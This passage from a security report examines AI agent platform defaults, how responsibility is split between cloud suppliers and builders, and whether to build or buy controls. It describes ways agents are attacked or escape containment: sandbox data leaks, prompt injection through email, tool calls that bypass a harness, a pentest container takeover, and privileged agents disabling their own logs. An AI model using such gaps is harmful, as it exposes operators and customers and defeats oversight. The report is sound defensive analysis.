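A loose role and a loose network mode also make each other more dangerous. The role determines which data a malicious script can read, and the network mode determines whether the script can send that data out. A builder who knows that one default is loose may rely on the other to contain the damage. Until April 2026, a team that used both the starter role and Sandbox mode could have been wrong to rely on either.

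### Defaults at other suppliers

This section discusses AWS at length partly because AWS documents its service in detail and because two research teams published accounts, with dates, of their dealings with it. Other suppliers have made similar choices.

Microsoft's closest parallel to the starter role is the identity that all unpublished agents in a Foundry project share. Microsoft's Agent Framework also treats the output of unlabelled tools as trusted, and the June 2026 documentation for Azure SRE Agent listed unrestricted network access as the default.

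By default, Claude Managed Agents probably leave the network open, and OpenClaw uses no sandbox. These examples come from hosted services, code libraries and free software, so commercial pressure on one cloud provider can't explain them all.

Google's agents, by contrast, start with only a few basic permissions, which shows that a large cloud provider can make narrow permissions the default. Google may not have chosen its other defaults as carefully.

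Microsoft's shared identity has one advantage over AWS's starter role because the sharing ends when the builder publishes the agent. AWS recommends replacing the starter role before production, but the builder has to remember to do it.

### How test settings reach live systems

Nobody appears to have counted how many live agents use the starter role, so the claim that quick-start settings end up in production rests on indirect evidence. BeyondTrust found the role in other open-source examples for the Code Interpreter, so developers can copy it without running the toolkit. The successful students in Bonn also relied on copied code, and the MCP servers without authentication are already live.

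Excess permissions also cause no errors. The developer who built the shop's agent in an afternoon may plan to tighten the role before launch, but the agent will still work if they forget.

AWS answered the report about the starter role with a warning. For Sandbox mode, it withdrew its first fix and then changed the mode's description. It also relied on a warning for the toolkit's successor, the AgentCore CLI. In June 2026, it described the policies the CLI creates as "designed for development and testing purposes" and unsuitable for production. Such a warning is accurate, but a developer can deploy an agent without opening the page it is on. The warning also makes it easier for the supplier to blame the customer after a breach.

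AWS's sample code can contradict its advice. Its permissions page from December 2026 describes a permission to identify users by a plain-text name that nobody verifies. If an application has verified login tokens, AWS tells the builder to explicitly deny this permission in production. But the sample role for running an agent, further down the same page, grants it, so a builder who copies the sample unchanged will grant it too.

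A warning would probably work better at deployment. In the Bonn experiments, an explicit request for security made a large difference. A deployment tool could prompt builders to say whether an agent will handle real customers and, if so, block deployment with a role meant for testing.

### Defaults that change later

Builders may have to recheck defaults they have already reviewed, because the provider can change them. In November 2026, AWS upgraded the "managed defaults" of the AgentCore harness, which supply a model, instructions and tools to builders who don't choose their own. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the built-in tools can now retrieve web pages, access files and delegate work to sub-agents. An agent that a security team approved in October might therefore have had new abilities a month later. A tool that fetches web pages also gives an agent that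 reads strangers' email a new way to leak data.

AWS announced this change and warned that "Managed defaults can evolve". It advises builders who need a fixed limit on what an agent can do to list the permitted tools individually, and that list overrides the defaults. The advice is good, but an agent that relies on the defaults can still change without its builder doing anything.

There is less evidence of unannounced changes by suppliers. AWS deployed its first fix for Sandbox mode and withdrew it within 17 days. BeyondTrust heard about the withdrawal because it had reported the problem, but it's unclear whether other customers did. Microsoft may also have changed Azure SRE Agent's network default between June and August 2026, but its descriptions conflict, so this is uncertain.

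AWS handled another change better. Since 20 July 2026, each new agent in supported regions has sent its activity traces to its own log by default, instead of one shared by all agents, so a company can control who reads each agent's traces. AWS announced the date and left older agents unchanged unless their owners opted in. This avoids breaking older agents, but any that their owners forget will keep the weaker setting.

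### Suppliers' reasons for loose defaults

AWS justifies the broad permissions as a way to make prototyping fast. This is a weak reason for letting an agent reach other agents' memory and container images. The toolkit creates the agent's own memory store and repository, so it can identify which ones belong to the agent. AWS's production example limits image downloads to one repository named after the agent. The toolkit could fill in that name automatically, since it already derives the role's name from the agent's name. The narrower permissions would take the developer no extra time, and the developer would probably not notice the difference.

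Speed is a better reason for broad access when it comes to business data. A tool's makers can't know which folders or tables a new agent will need, and a developer who has to request each one separately may give up on the tool. A broad grant is defensible here if it applies only in a test account with no real customer data and expires after a week or two. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can already help narrow the grant afterwards by drafting a policy from the actions the agent has performed. Someone still has to review the draft, because it will allow anything the agent did by mistake during the test and leave out rare tasks such as the shop's year-end accounts.

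By December 2026, AWS was giving a different reason for the permissions that developers need to deploy agents with the CLI. It says projects use different resources, so no single least-privilege policy fits them all. That is true, but each project declares its resources before the CLI deploys it, so the CLI has most of the information it would need to propose a policy for that project.

AWS explained that Sandbox mode left internet name lookups on because code needs them to reach AWS's S3 storage. The repair in April suggests that AWS could close the gap without cutting off S3. The withdrawn fix suggests that this was difficult, which may explain the delay. The difficulty doesn't excuse the wording, which AWS could have corrected in September, as soon as it had reproduced the problem.

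Suppliers also have to keep their customers' services running. AgentCore's gateway lets builders limit how many requests a caller may make, but it fails open: if the limiter briefly fails, the gateway lets the affected request through. This makes sense when the limit protects a server from overload. But if the shop used the same feature to slow down refunds, a fault would lift the limit without anyone deciding to. Suppliers should state which of their limits fail open and shouldn't offer those as protection against fraud.

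Framework makers don't know which account should receive a payment, but they could require builders to specify it. A framework could refuse to run any tool that spends money, deletes data or sends messages until the builder has attached a policy to it. Builders would have to mark such tools, or the framework could require a policy for every unmarked tool. A sudden change would break many working agents, so the requirement should apply only to new projects. A new refund agent with no policy attached would then fail on its first test refund, before any customer's money is involved.

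## When is it better to build a control oneself?

A team may decide to write its own controls after learning that its starter role gave access to a whole cloud account. Some of that work is unavoidable. A shop, for example, has to write its own refund policy because nobody else knows its rules. The harder choice is whether to also write and maintain the mechanism, such as the sandbox, the credential proxy or the gateway that applies the policy.

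### What teams do now

Many teams already build much of the agent themselves. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use. Seventeen had written their own agent software and called the model directly, and the other three used an outside framework. But in the same researchers' survey of 86 deployed systems, 61% used a framework.

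The two samples probably explain much of the difference. Pan and colleagues began their interviews with contacts at large technology companies and recruited survey respondents through events, an online course and social media. They present their findings as evidence of how teams approach the work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Neither figure measures how many teams write their own security controls. A team without a framework can still run its agent's code in a cloud provider's microVM, and a team that uses LangGraph may write every permission check itself.

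The interviewed teams said they avoided frameworks because they needed to connect the agent to their company's own systems, found the basic loop easy to write, or had a company security policy that prohibited certain outside libraries. Such policies show that some companies distrust outside code, but not that their own code is safer. The teams put quality and correctness ahead of security and relied mostly on simple limits, such as giving the agent read-only access.

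Other studies of practice also contain little about security as a reason to build. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks by practitioners and identified seven factors, none of them security, that lead teams to start from scratch or adapt an existing system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends custom software for teams that have strict limits on cost or delay, run into bugs caused by a framework's design, need close control over what the model reads, or sell a product that depends on its harness. These are good reasons to write an agent loop but not a sandbox.

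Industry surveys cover security more directly, but companies that sell agent security paid for them. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence. Of these leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure this. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Zenity, 58% of respondents said detection and response took them at least five hours.

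These are respondents' own estimates, and neither result separates custom controls from bought ones. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Su and colleagues measured security outcomes. There appears to be no published comparison of how often attackers succeed against teams that build their controls and teams that buy them, so the arguments for and against building rest on indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues also compared 59 papers with the products in use and found that researchers pay little attention to the mechanisms practitioners use.

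### Reasons to build

The best-supported reason to build a control oneself is that the available controls may not fit a team's rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers write plain-text instructions for Claude Code. A model identified 870 security rules in the files and compared them with Claude Code's documented controls, and two security practitioners checked a sample. The estimated share of rules with a matching control ranged from 4.4% under the strictest standard to about 16% under the loosest, depending on how much of the rule the control had to cover.

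Claude Code can enforce a rule against running a particular command by blocking that command. A rule to publish software only as part of a release is harder to enforce, because Claude Code can block publishing or ask for approval every time but can't detect whether a release is under way. It also has no built-in control that checks whether a log contains a customer's location.

Yan studied one product and mostly small, recent projects, and some of the teams may enforce their rules elsewhere. Yan also didn't count hooks as built-in controls, because developers have to write code for them. A team could add many of the missing checks through a hook or a separate scanner and keep Claude Code's sandbox. The study therefore makes a stronger case for custom rules than for custom mechanisms.

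Teams may also want to see how a control works. When OpenAI launched its new Agents SDK, it acknowledged that development kits from model providers "often lack enough visibility into the harness". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automatic decisions by a model, with limited transparency and control. If the shop writes its own permission check, its developer can find out exactly why the check refused a refund.

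A team doesn't always need to build a control to learn how it behaves, though. BeyondTrust found through testing that data could leave AWS's Sandbox mode, and a team could run similar tests on the services it uses. This takes less work than writing a replacement, but the team has to repeat the tests when the service changes.

Another reason to build a control oneself is that a supplier can change a service that customers rely on, as AWS did when it gave its default harness new tools. The best evidence that such changes cause problems comes from model upgrades. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old models running beside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent's workflow. A team that relies on a supplier's classifier to catch hostile emails could have a similar problem after an update. A team with its own classifier could at least choose when to change it.

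Companies that use several clouds have a further reason to build their own controls. One of the interviewed teams wrote its own software for coordinating agents because its clients' environments varied so much. Identity services also work best in their supplier's cloud. A company with agents on both AWS and Azure may have to write the same refund rule twice and keep both versions consistent, unless it puts its own gateway in front of the refund service.

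### Reasons not to build

Writing a secure control takes expertise that most teams don't have. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe attacks they carried out in 2025 to find weaknesses in two proprietary agent products. One was an assistant that diagnoses bugs in code repositories. Its developers had written a filter that allowed only approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs. The testers got around the filter, took control of the container and reached storage that held copies of other repositories.

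The other product was a platform on which users design their own agents. Its containers had unrestricted outbound network access, and files from one session remained in later ones. The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

Two tests are too few to show how often custom controls fail, and Eykholt and colleagues didn't test bought controls for comparison. But both products had been through stricter development and review than a small company could manage. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that developers need ready-made, hardened sandboxes they can add with a simple call, without becoming security experts.

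Application builders have to maintain a control they write for as long as they use it, even if a coding agent writes the first version in an afternoon. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study based on a survey and 20 interviews in 12 organisations, found that as writing software takes less effort, the bottleneck moves to specification, review, deployment and maintenance, among other tasks. The teams also struggled with "comprehension debt", which builds up when they run code they don't fully understand. This is particularly dangerous in a security control, because someone has to judge whether a later change has opened a gap.

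Controls close to the operating system can stop working when the system is updated, even if nobody changes their code. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tested ActPlane, which enforces rules inside the Linux kernel. It failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried, so they kept the test machine on the third. If a kernel update broke a control that a team had built itself, the team would have to repair it or postpone the update, which may contain security fixes.

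A custom control may also have flaws that nobody else will find. Two security companies examined AWS's agent service and published their findings, which helped every customer who read them. Outside researchers are unlikely to examine the shop's private credential proxy. Attackers also have less reason to study it, because a flaw would give them access to only one shop. That protection disappears if the shop becomes a worthwhile target.

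Asking a model to review the code may not solve this problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model tends to miss the same kinds of flaw in review that it introduces when writing code, and compares this to a monoculture, in which one weakness affects everything at once. If thousands of teams ask the same few models for a credential proxy, their "custom" controls may share many flaws.

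### An illustrative calculation

Shared controls and custom ones fail in different patterns. Suppose 1,000 teams each write their own control and 20% misconfigure it, while a supplier's shared control has a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes every customer. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

With custom controls, 200 teams are exposed (1,000 × 0.20). With the shared control, the expected number is 20 (1,000 × 0.02). If every team uses both and an attacker has to defeat both, the expected number is 4 (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20), provided the failures are independent.

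| Protection | Expected number of exposed teams | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Custom control | 200 | About 200 teams are exposed |
| Shared control | 20 | 98% chance that no team is exposed, 2% chance that all 1,000 are |
| Both | 4 | 98% chance that no team is exposed, 2% chance that about 200 are |

The shared control cuts the average risk tenfold, but its worst case is five times as bad. A single shop will care mostly about its own risk, which falls from 20% to 2%. A regulator responsible for 1,000 hospitals may worry more about the small chance that all fail on the same day.

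A supplier can also fix a shared flaw for everyone at once, although AWS took more than seven months to close the gap in Sandbox mode. The 200 teams with misconfigured controls each have to find their own mistake, and some never will.

The figure of 4 is too low if the two layers tend to fail together. If 50% of custom controls fail when the shared control has a flaw, instead of 20%, the expected number of exposed teams rises to 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 10. If all of them fail, the number is 20, and the custom controls add no protection.

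Both controls could fail together if the shop's refund check runs inside the shared sandbox, since an attacker who breaks out of the sandbox might also be able to change the check. They could also fail together if they use the same faulty library. People can create a similar dependence when each side relies on the other for safeguards. The developers of the agent design platform expected users to add them, while a user might reasonably assume that the platform already had them.

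Custom controls can also share flaws. If all 1,000 teams copied the same sample code, and that code had a 20% chance of a flaw, the expected number of exposed teams would still be 200. But either all the teams would be exposed or none would, so they would face the same worst case as with the shared control, at ten times the probability.

Programs written by different coding agents may not fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents with 23 different models write the same missile-launch decision program in three languages. The program came from a famous 1986 experiment in which human programmers had also made many of the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 versions that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures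 had been independent.

Redundancy still helped, reducing the average number of inputs that caused a failure from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote. If the versions had failed independently, the average for the groups should have been less than one. A second layer can therefore be worth having even if it shares some weaknesses with the first, but multiplying the two failure rates can greatly overstate the benefit.

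Ron and colleagues used random inputs, but an attacker would look for an input that defeats both layers. The layers should therefore work in different ways. The shop gets more protection from a microVM combined with a refund limit in its payment service than from two filters that read the same email.

### Between building and buying

Several arrangements let a team take over part of a control and leave the rest to a supplier.

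| Arrangement | Dependence it removes | Duty it hands back |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source runtime | One company's hosting and product decisions | Running and updating the sandbox |
| Portable workspace description | One sandbox provider | Checking each provider's isolation and network settings |
| Self-hosted sandbox with a supplier's harness | The supplier's machines for running code and storing files | Isolation, network limits, logs and software images |
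| Gateway for several frameworks | One framework's permission checks | Sending every call through the gateway and writing its policy |

microsandbox is an open-source runtime that puts each sandbox in its own microVM. A team can run it on its own computers or in the company's managed cloud with the same code, and companies can ask to evaluate a version for their own cloud accounts. If the hosted service closed or became too expensive, a customer could keep using the runtime. The team can also inspect the source code, although this only helps if someone on the team knows what to look for.

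A team that hosts microsandbox itself has to keep the machines secure and install updates. In both the self-hosted and managed versions, sandboxes can reach the public internet by default, so a team that wants to limit them to certain destinations has to write the list itself. Sandboxes can't reach private networks or the addresses that expose cloud credentials, and customers of the managed cloud can't lift this block.

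OpenAI's Agents SDK makes it easier to change sandbox providers. The builder describes the agent's workspace in a "Manifest", which lists the files to load, the output folders and any connected storage, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. The SDK can then create that workspace with any of seven supported providers or in the builder's own sandbox.

A Manifest doesn't carry over a provider's network defaults, so a shop that moves from a provider that blocks network access by default to one that allows it could lose a control without changing anything in the workspace. The shop should run the same tests after every move, for example checking that a script can't contact an unapproved address. It still depends on OpenAI's harness, which OpenAI designed to suit its own models.

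Customers of Claude Managed Agents can run the sandbox themselves while Anthropic runs only the harness. Files, software packages and code execution then stay on machines the customer controls, or with a provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. A related feature, MCP tunnels, lets the agent use tools on a private network without exposing those tools to the internet. The customer installs a small gateway that makes an outgoing connection to Anthropic. Anthropic launched the tunnels as a research preview.

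When a company moves the agent's sandbox into its own environment, Anthropic says that files and repositories stay there, but whatever a tool returns still goes to the model, which runs elsewhere. If the agent opens a patient's record to summarise it, the text of that record goes to Anthropic. A company that moves its sandbox for legal reasons therefore needs to check which data the law covers, and may have to limit what its tools return. The company also can't keep the agent running during an outage of Anthropic's harness.

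A gateway that supports several frameworks lets a team change frameworks without rewriting its permission rules. Red Hat offers a platform that supplies identity, sandboxing and tool permissions to agents built with LangChain, CrewAI, Google's development kit or plain Python. Red Hat argues that if each team puts security in its own agent's code, every team has to reinvent it. This is a good argument for a company with dozens of agents.

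Red Hat gives the example of an agent that charged $4,000 to the wrong customer's account, and says the platform could have addressed this without any change to the agent. But it concedes that its gateway would have limited only which services the agent could call. The billing service would still have had to check which account was valid. Scoped access also has to be configured, because by default agents reach MCP tools with the developer's own credentials, which often allow more than a production agent needs.

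To measure how much can get past a gateway, Toyoda and colleagues combined an agent's own permission checks with a Microsoft gateway and replayed 15 fixed actions. The controls checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included direct network connections and file changes, took effect without any check. A company that uses a gateway for all its agents therefore still needs a sandbox around each of them. It also depends on the gateway's supplier, though less so if the gateway is open source.

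### Three different builders

A small team such as the shop's should normally buy the sandbox, the identity service and the gateway, because it has no security specialist and an attacker needs only one mistake in a home-made version. It can use the time it saves to write its own refund check, which no supplier can write, and to test the settings of the controls it bought. It should also keep its rules in an open format such as Cedar, so that it can change suppliers without starting again. Depending on one cloud is reasonable for a shop with a single agent.

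A regulated firm, such as a hospital or a bank, may not be allowed to send certain files to an outside service. It often has a security department and its own systems for logging and network control, so it can run an open-source runtime or a self-hosted sandbox and maintain it. It still has little reason to write its own hypervisor or invent a token format. If it doesn't have the staff to update and regularly test what it runs, a supplier's service under a suitable contract may be safer.

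A platform company that runs agents for thousands of customers has the best case for building its own controls. It can spread the cost of a security team across those customers, it may need the same controls in several clouds, and the harness may be the product it sells. But it then becomes a supplier, so a single flaw can expose all its customers. It should hire outside testers, place its own controls inside a cloud provider's machine boundary, and ship safe defaults. The design platform that Eykholt and colleagues broke into left those safeguards to its users.

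## What remains the application builder's responsibility?

An application builder that buys its sandbox, identity service and gateway still has to find out which security duties remain its own. Cloud providers publish lists of these duties. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the traditional division, in which AWS handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure, and the customer handles security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever the customer runs and configures there. This division predates AI agents and doesn't settle who is responsible for a program that chooses its own actions.

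### How suppliers divide the duties

The suppliers agree on the broad division of responsibility. They secure the machines and isolate each customer's agents from other customers' agents, while the customer decides what its agents may do and which data they may use. OpenAI says that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome".

The table compares four suppliers. Microsoft's row combines *What are hosted agents?*, written while hosted agents were in preview, with a separate Microsoft note on the risks of its Foundry Agent Service. OpenAI's row covers any agent that a provider operates for a customer.

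| Supplier | What the supplier does | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Hardware, isolation between microVMs, kernel updates, availability | Agent code, access rights, matching sessions to users, network settings, prompt injection |
| Microsoft | Hosting, scaling, conversation state, identities, monitoring tools | Choice of task, legal duties, outside tools and the data sent to them |
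| OpenAI | Service security, separation of customers, protection of stored credentials | Who may start the agent, its data and authority, approvals |
| Anthropic | Model training, monitoring for attacks, tests by outside experts | Tools, data, permissions, environment |

Google Cloud calls its general approach "shared fate", meaning that it also helps customers set up their side securely. Its agents start with only a few basic permissions, which fits that description.

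The division can depend on how the builder packages the agent. AWS updates the operating system's kernel for every agent on AgentCore Runtime. If the builder uploads code directly, AWS also updates the language runtime until support for that version ends. AWS suggests container images to customers who worry that an automatic fix could break their code, but anyone who uses one has to rebuild it themselves to get security fixes.

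If a provider runs the harness and the shop runs a connector to its own order database, the shop is still responsible for the connector. OpenAI notes that this holds even when the remote agent starts the request.

### Gaps between the lists

Anthropic describes an agent as a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and warns that a weakness in any of them can expose the whole system. It doesn't say who is responsible for each part. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, nevertheless presents the four parts as a division of responsibility in which the customer is responsible for everything except the model. Pik's company sells security for the harness, tools and environment.

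This reading doesn't fit Anthropic's hosted service, where Anthropic runs the harness and, by default, the sandbox. The word "harness" adds to the confusion because Anthropic uses it in two senses. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, it means the agent's instructions and guardrails, which customers largely write, while in the hosted service it means the program that runs the agent's loop.

AWS divides every duty between itself and the customer, and makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. It assigns none to the company that trained the model, even though the customer can't retrain the model.

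One Microsoft page says Agent Service handles "security, compliance, and governance", while the risk note makes customers responsible for working out their own legal obligations. Both can be true, because Microsoft can run a compliant data centre without knowing whether a customer's agent gives unlawful advice. But a manager who reads only the first page could conclude that Microsoft takes care of all compliance.

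Responsibility for filtering is similarly unclear. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* includes platform-level safety controls among the provider's usual tasks, but on a page about hosted agents, Microsoft tells customers to supply their own content filters or other safety systems. The difference may be because a hosted agent runs the customer's own code and can connect to outside systems. Either way, the shop has to check whether any filter screens the email its agent reads.

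### One weakness, three owners

A flaw in AWS's managed harness shows how much the choice of product matters. Until 31 July 2026, a signed-in caller could make the harness run one of its tools directly, bypassing the model and the security controls around it, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026). AWS then started rejecting such requests on its servers, and customers didn't have to do anything.

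The managed harness is built on AgentCore Runtime, but customers who run their own agent program on the Runtime don't get this protection. AWS's *Security and access controls* tells them to check incoming requests themselves and remove any ready-made tool calls. Strands Agents, an open-source framework from AWS, has a similar documented design. Its Python version trusts the message history it receives, so builders who fill that history from an outside source have to check it first.

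This difference exists because AWS decides what its own harness accepts but can't know which messages a customer's program should accept. Still, a team that leaves the managed harness to get more control over its agent could lose the check without noticing. The limits in the shop's refund service would apply in all three cases, because they don't depend on how the call came about.

Application builders also have to install the library fixes that providers publish. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) describes a flaw in the AgentCore Python library that could let a signed-in user run arbitrary commands in the Code Interpreter's sandbox. The flaw affects versions before 1.18.1, so builders using an older version have to upgrade.

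### Duties without the means

Some of these lists give the customer a duty it can't fully perform. The clearest example is preventing prompt injection, which nobody can yet do reliably. The shop can check the form of incoming requests and limit what a hijacked agent can do, and it should promise its own customers no more than that.

AWS places a small program in every AgentCore microVM to manage the session and provide shell access. AWS makes the customer responsible for everything inside the microVM, including contact between the agent and this program, and advises builders not to let agents send arbitrary requests to the microVM they run in. The shop can remove a general web-request tool, but an agent that runs scripts has other ways to make such requests. AWS says misuse would affect only the current session, which makes the gap easier to accept.

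On AgentCore Instances, AWS holds the customer responsible for whatever an agent with elevated privileges does on its machine. Such an agent can stop the programs that collect its logs, so the shop may have to explain actions that those logs don't show. It would still have some evidence from CloudTrail, which records activity in the AWS account, and VPC Flow Logs, which record network traffic. AWS can also still shut the machine down.

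AWS has no separate permission for this setting, so anyone who can create or update an agent's runtime can also give the agent elevated privileges. The shop has to limit who can make such changes and watch CloudTrail for them. Turning the setting off doesn't affect a session that a privileged agent has already started, so the shop has to end that session too.

Microsoft goes further with its Browser Automation Tool, which lets an agent operate websites, by assigning the customer responsibility and liability for any use of it. Microsoft warns that a hostile page or a mistake by the model can lead to unintended commands. The customer can't repair the tool or the model, so it can only restrict the accounts the browser uses or choose another method. For refunds, a direct connection to the payment provider is safer.

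It is fairer to expect the shop to match sessions to users, because only the shop knows who its users are and it can write the check in its own server. A supplier that hands over a duty should also provide a setting to control the risk and a record that shows whether the setting worked.

### What the shop has to decide before launch

The application builder has to decide whether an agent should issue refunds at all, even if the supplier's defaults are perfect. Microsoft advises caution with actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, such as financial transactions. Its example for retail is an agent that recommends gifts. A shop could have the agent prepare refunds for an employee to send, or it could use an ordinary web form for common claims. A team that treats a payment tool in a supplier's catalogue as a recommendation may never consider these alternatives.

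If the shop goes ahead, someone there has to be responsible for each tool and data source. OpenAI warns that a connection that only reads data today may be able to change it after an update, and recommends blocking new abilities until the person responsible has reviewed them. Pik describes a team that found 14 connected MCP servers. Three had changed in the previous week without review, and one had gained an ability since its approval. This is a vendor's anecdote, but the risk is real. Microsoft says it hasn't tested or verified the outside systems its customers connect. If the shop assumes that its supplier has checked them, a parcel-tracking tool could gain the ability to message customers, and the agent could use it the same day.

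Callers can also change an agent's set-up through the requests they send. According to AWS, a request to the managed harness can specify a different model or a different source for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. Some model settings can send the request, with the session's credentials, to another address. The harness checks the structure of a request but passes these settings on unchanged. If the shop's server does not filter them out, customers can change the agent's configuration, so the server should accept only the customer's message and fill in the rest itself.

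The harness also doesn't limit the agent's behaviour, so without a refund policy the agent can issue any refund the shop's payment provider will accept.

OpenAI suggests setting the limits by asking what is the most serious thing the agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to €200 per customer per day, and 5,000 customers have recent orders large enough to reach that limit. A hijacked agent could stay within the limit for every customer and still pay out €1 million in a day. The attacker might gain little, since the money goes back to the customers' cards, but the shop would lose it. A second limit of €10,000 a day for the whole shop would reduce the worst case to a hundredth of that. This limit has to leave room for the shop's normal refunds, including those in the busy week after Christmas.

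A supplier can't make employees pay attention to the approval button it provides. Pik argues that human oversight has failed, citing Anthropic's finding that developers approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. The figure alone doesn't show this, because most of the requests may have been harmless. The shop could measure the problem by occasionally adding a fake refund request that an employee ought to refuse. If it just assumes that the approval feature works, the feature may delay refunds without adding any protection.

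Application builders have to replace other starter settings besides the broad starter role. AWS's sample role for the managed harness lets an agent call every foundation model in every region, so a hijacked agent could run up a large bill. Harness sessions also run on the public network by default. AWS also warns that an agent shouldn't have more rights than the people who can call it. For example, a temporary employee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could get around that rule if allowed to use the refund agent.

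If a gateway sits in front of the agent, the builder also has to configure the runtime to accept only requests from the gateway. AWS does not do this automatically. Without this setting, callers who can reach the runtime directly bypass the gateway's policies and filters.

The shop also has to test the finished system. AWS says that outside auditors regularly test its infrastructure, but they don't test the shop's combination of tools. OpenAI recommends testing combinations because two acceptable tools can be dangerous together. For example, an attacker could steal customer records by using one tool to read them and another to email them out. Model developers' test results can't replace this test either. Anthropic acknowledges that each company uses its own methods to test resistance to prompt injection and that nobody independently verifies the results.

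### What the shop has to do after launch

Suppliers collect logs, but only the shop can tell when a day's activity is unusual. On AgentCore, one log shows who called the agent and another shows which command ran, so someone has to match the entries by request number. The shop also has to set its own alarms, for example when refunds reach three times their usual total. Without alarms, it may not learn of a fraud until its accountant finds it, even if the logs recorded it completely.

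A company's definition of an incident also matters. Pik reports that Ilya Kabanov analyzed six US standards and federal frameworks and found that all of them leave out harm an agent causes without an attacker. A company that copied its definition from these documents might not investigate a hundred refunds an agent issued by mistake, because no attacker was involved.

When something goes wrong, a "stop" button may not end the refunds. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may not cancel a token it has already passed to another service, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The shop needs to do both, and to hold any refunds still in the queue. OpenAI recommends practising before giving an agent broad autonomy. The shop could time how long the employee on duty on a Sunday evening takes to complete all these steps.

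The shop is also responsible for repairing the harm. A supplier can restore the agent's files from a snapshot, but it can't restore the money the agent paid out. The shop has to find the affected orders, ask the payment provider which refunds it can still cancel, correct the accounts and write to customers, including honest ones whose claims the agent wrongly refused. AWS's lists don't assign this work to either side, though OpenAI includes recovery in its response plan. If the shop waits for its supplier to act, it may be too late to cancel a payment.

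### Checking a control that someone else built

The shop can check most bought controls in a few minutes:

1. Read the actual setting in the live account, and note the date and the software version. The documentation may describe a different version, and the account may contain an old exception.
2. Attempt a harmless action that the control should refuse. Then attempt a similar action that it should allow.
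3. Confirm that the first action failed and the second succeeded. Find the log entry for the refusal, and check that it names the control responsible.
4. Repeat the test after every update to the model, framework, runtime or tools, and at regular intervals in case the supplier makes a change without announcing it.

To test a network block, the shop could run a script in the sandbox that requests a page from a website the shop owns but hasn't put on the list of permitted addresses. The script should then contact the payment provider's test service, which is on the list. If both requests fail, the network may simply be down. To test a refund limit of €100, the script could request €101 and then €99 on a test order, using a test card.

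The log entry matters because the refusal may have come from the model rather than the control. ConstantX's testers couldn't rule that out for NemoClaw. The script should therefore send the €101 refund directly to the enforcement point, bypassing the model.

One blocked attempt also doesn't prove that every route is closed, as the gap in AWS's Sandbox mode showed. The shop should test each route it knows about and rely on outside researchers for the others. It can't test some controls, such as the separation between customers in a shared data centre. For these, OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence the provider can supply.

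### Advice from NIST and OWASP

The suppliers' lists are not law, and neither is most of the official guidance on agents. In January 2026, NIST requested information on threats to agents, security practices, and ways to assess agents and restrict their environments. The request drew 932 public comments, according to Pik. NIST has since started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published a summary of the responses. These documents may shape later standards, but they don't bind suppliers or builders. A large customer can still make such guidance binding on its suppliers by writing it into a contract.

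OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It lists these risks:

- hijacking of the agent's goal, for example by prompt injection
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identities and privileges
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory or context
- insecure communication between agents
- failures that spread from one agent to others
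- exploitation of people's trust in an agent
- rogue agents

The list is voluntary and describes risks, so it doesn't settle who should deal with them. A runtime can do the most about unexpected code execution, and a model's developer can make goal hijacking less likely. Preventing tool misuse depends heavily on the builder's policy. The shop also has to deal with the risk that an employee approves a refund because the agent's explanation sounds convincing. A supplier's claim to "cover" all ten risks is therefore of little use unless the supplier also explains what the customer still has to do.

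### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act creates binding duties, mostly for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers have to sell these products with a secure default configuration where that requirement applies, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours.

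The Act covers agent frameworks sold to customers in the EU. It can also cover a free framework if the company that supplies it uses it to make money in other ways, such as by selling a connected service. The Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as having a security policy, and don't face fines. A company that builds a free component into its own commercial product still has to check that component's security.

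It is less clear how the Act applies to hosted services. It covers remote processing that a manufacturer provides and that a product needs for one of its functions, but not cloud services in general. Those come under NIS2, another EU law, which requires cloud providers to manage security risks but, unlike the Act, does not expressly require secure default settings. The Act may or may not cover a runtime that depends on a downloadable toolkit, so it is uncertain whether it would prohibit something like AWS's starter role, which a downloaded tool created in a cloud account.

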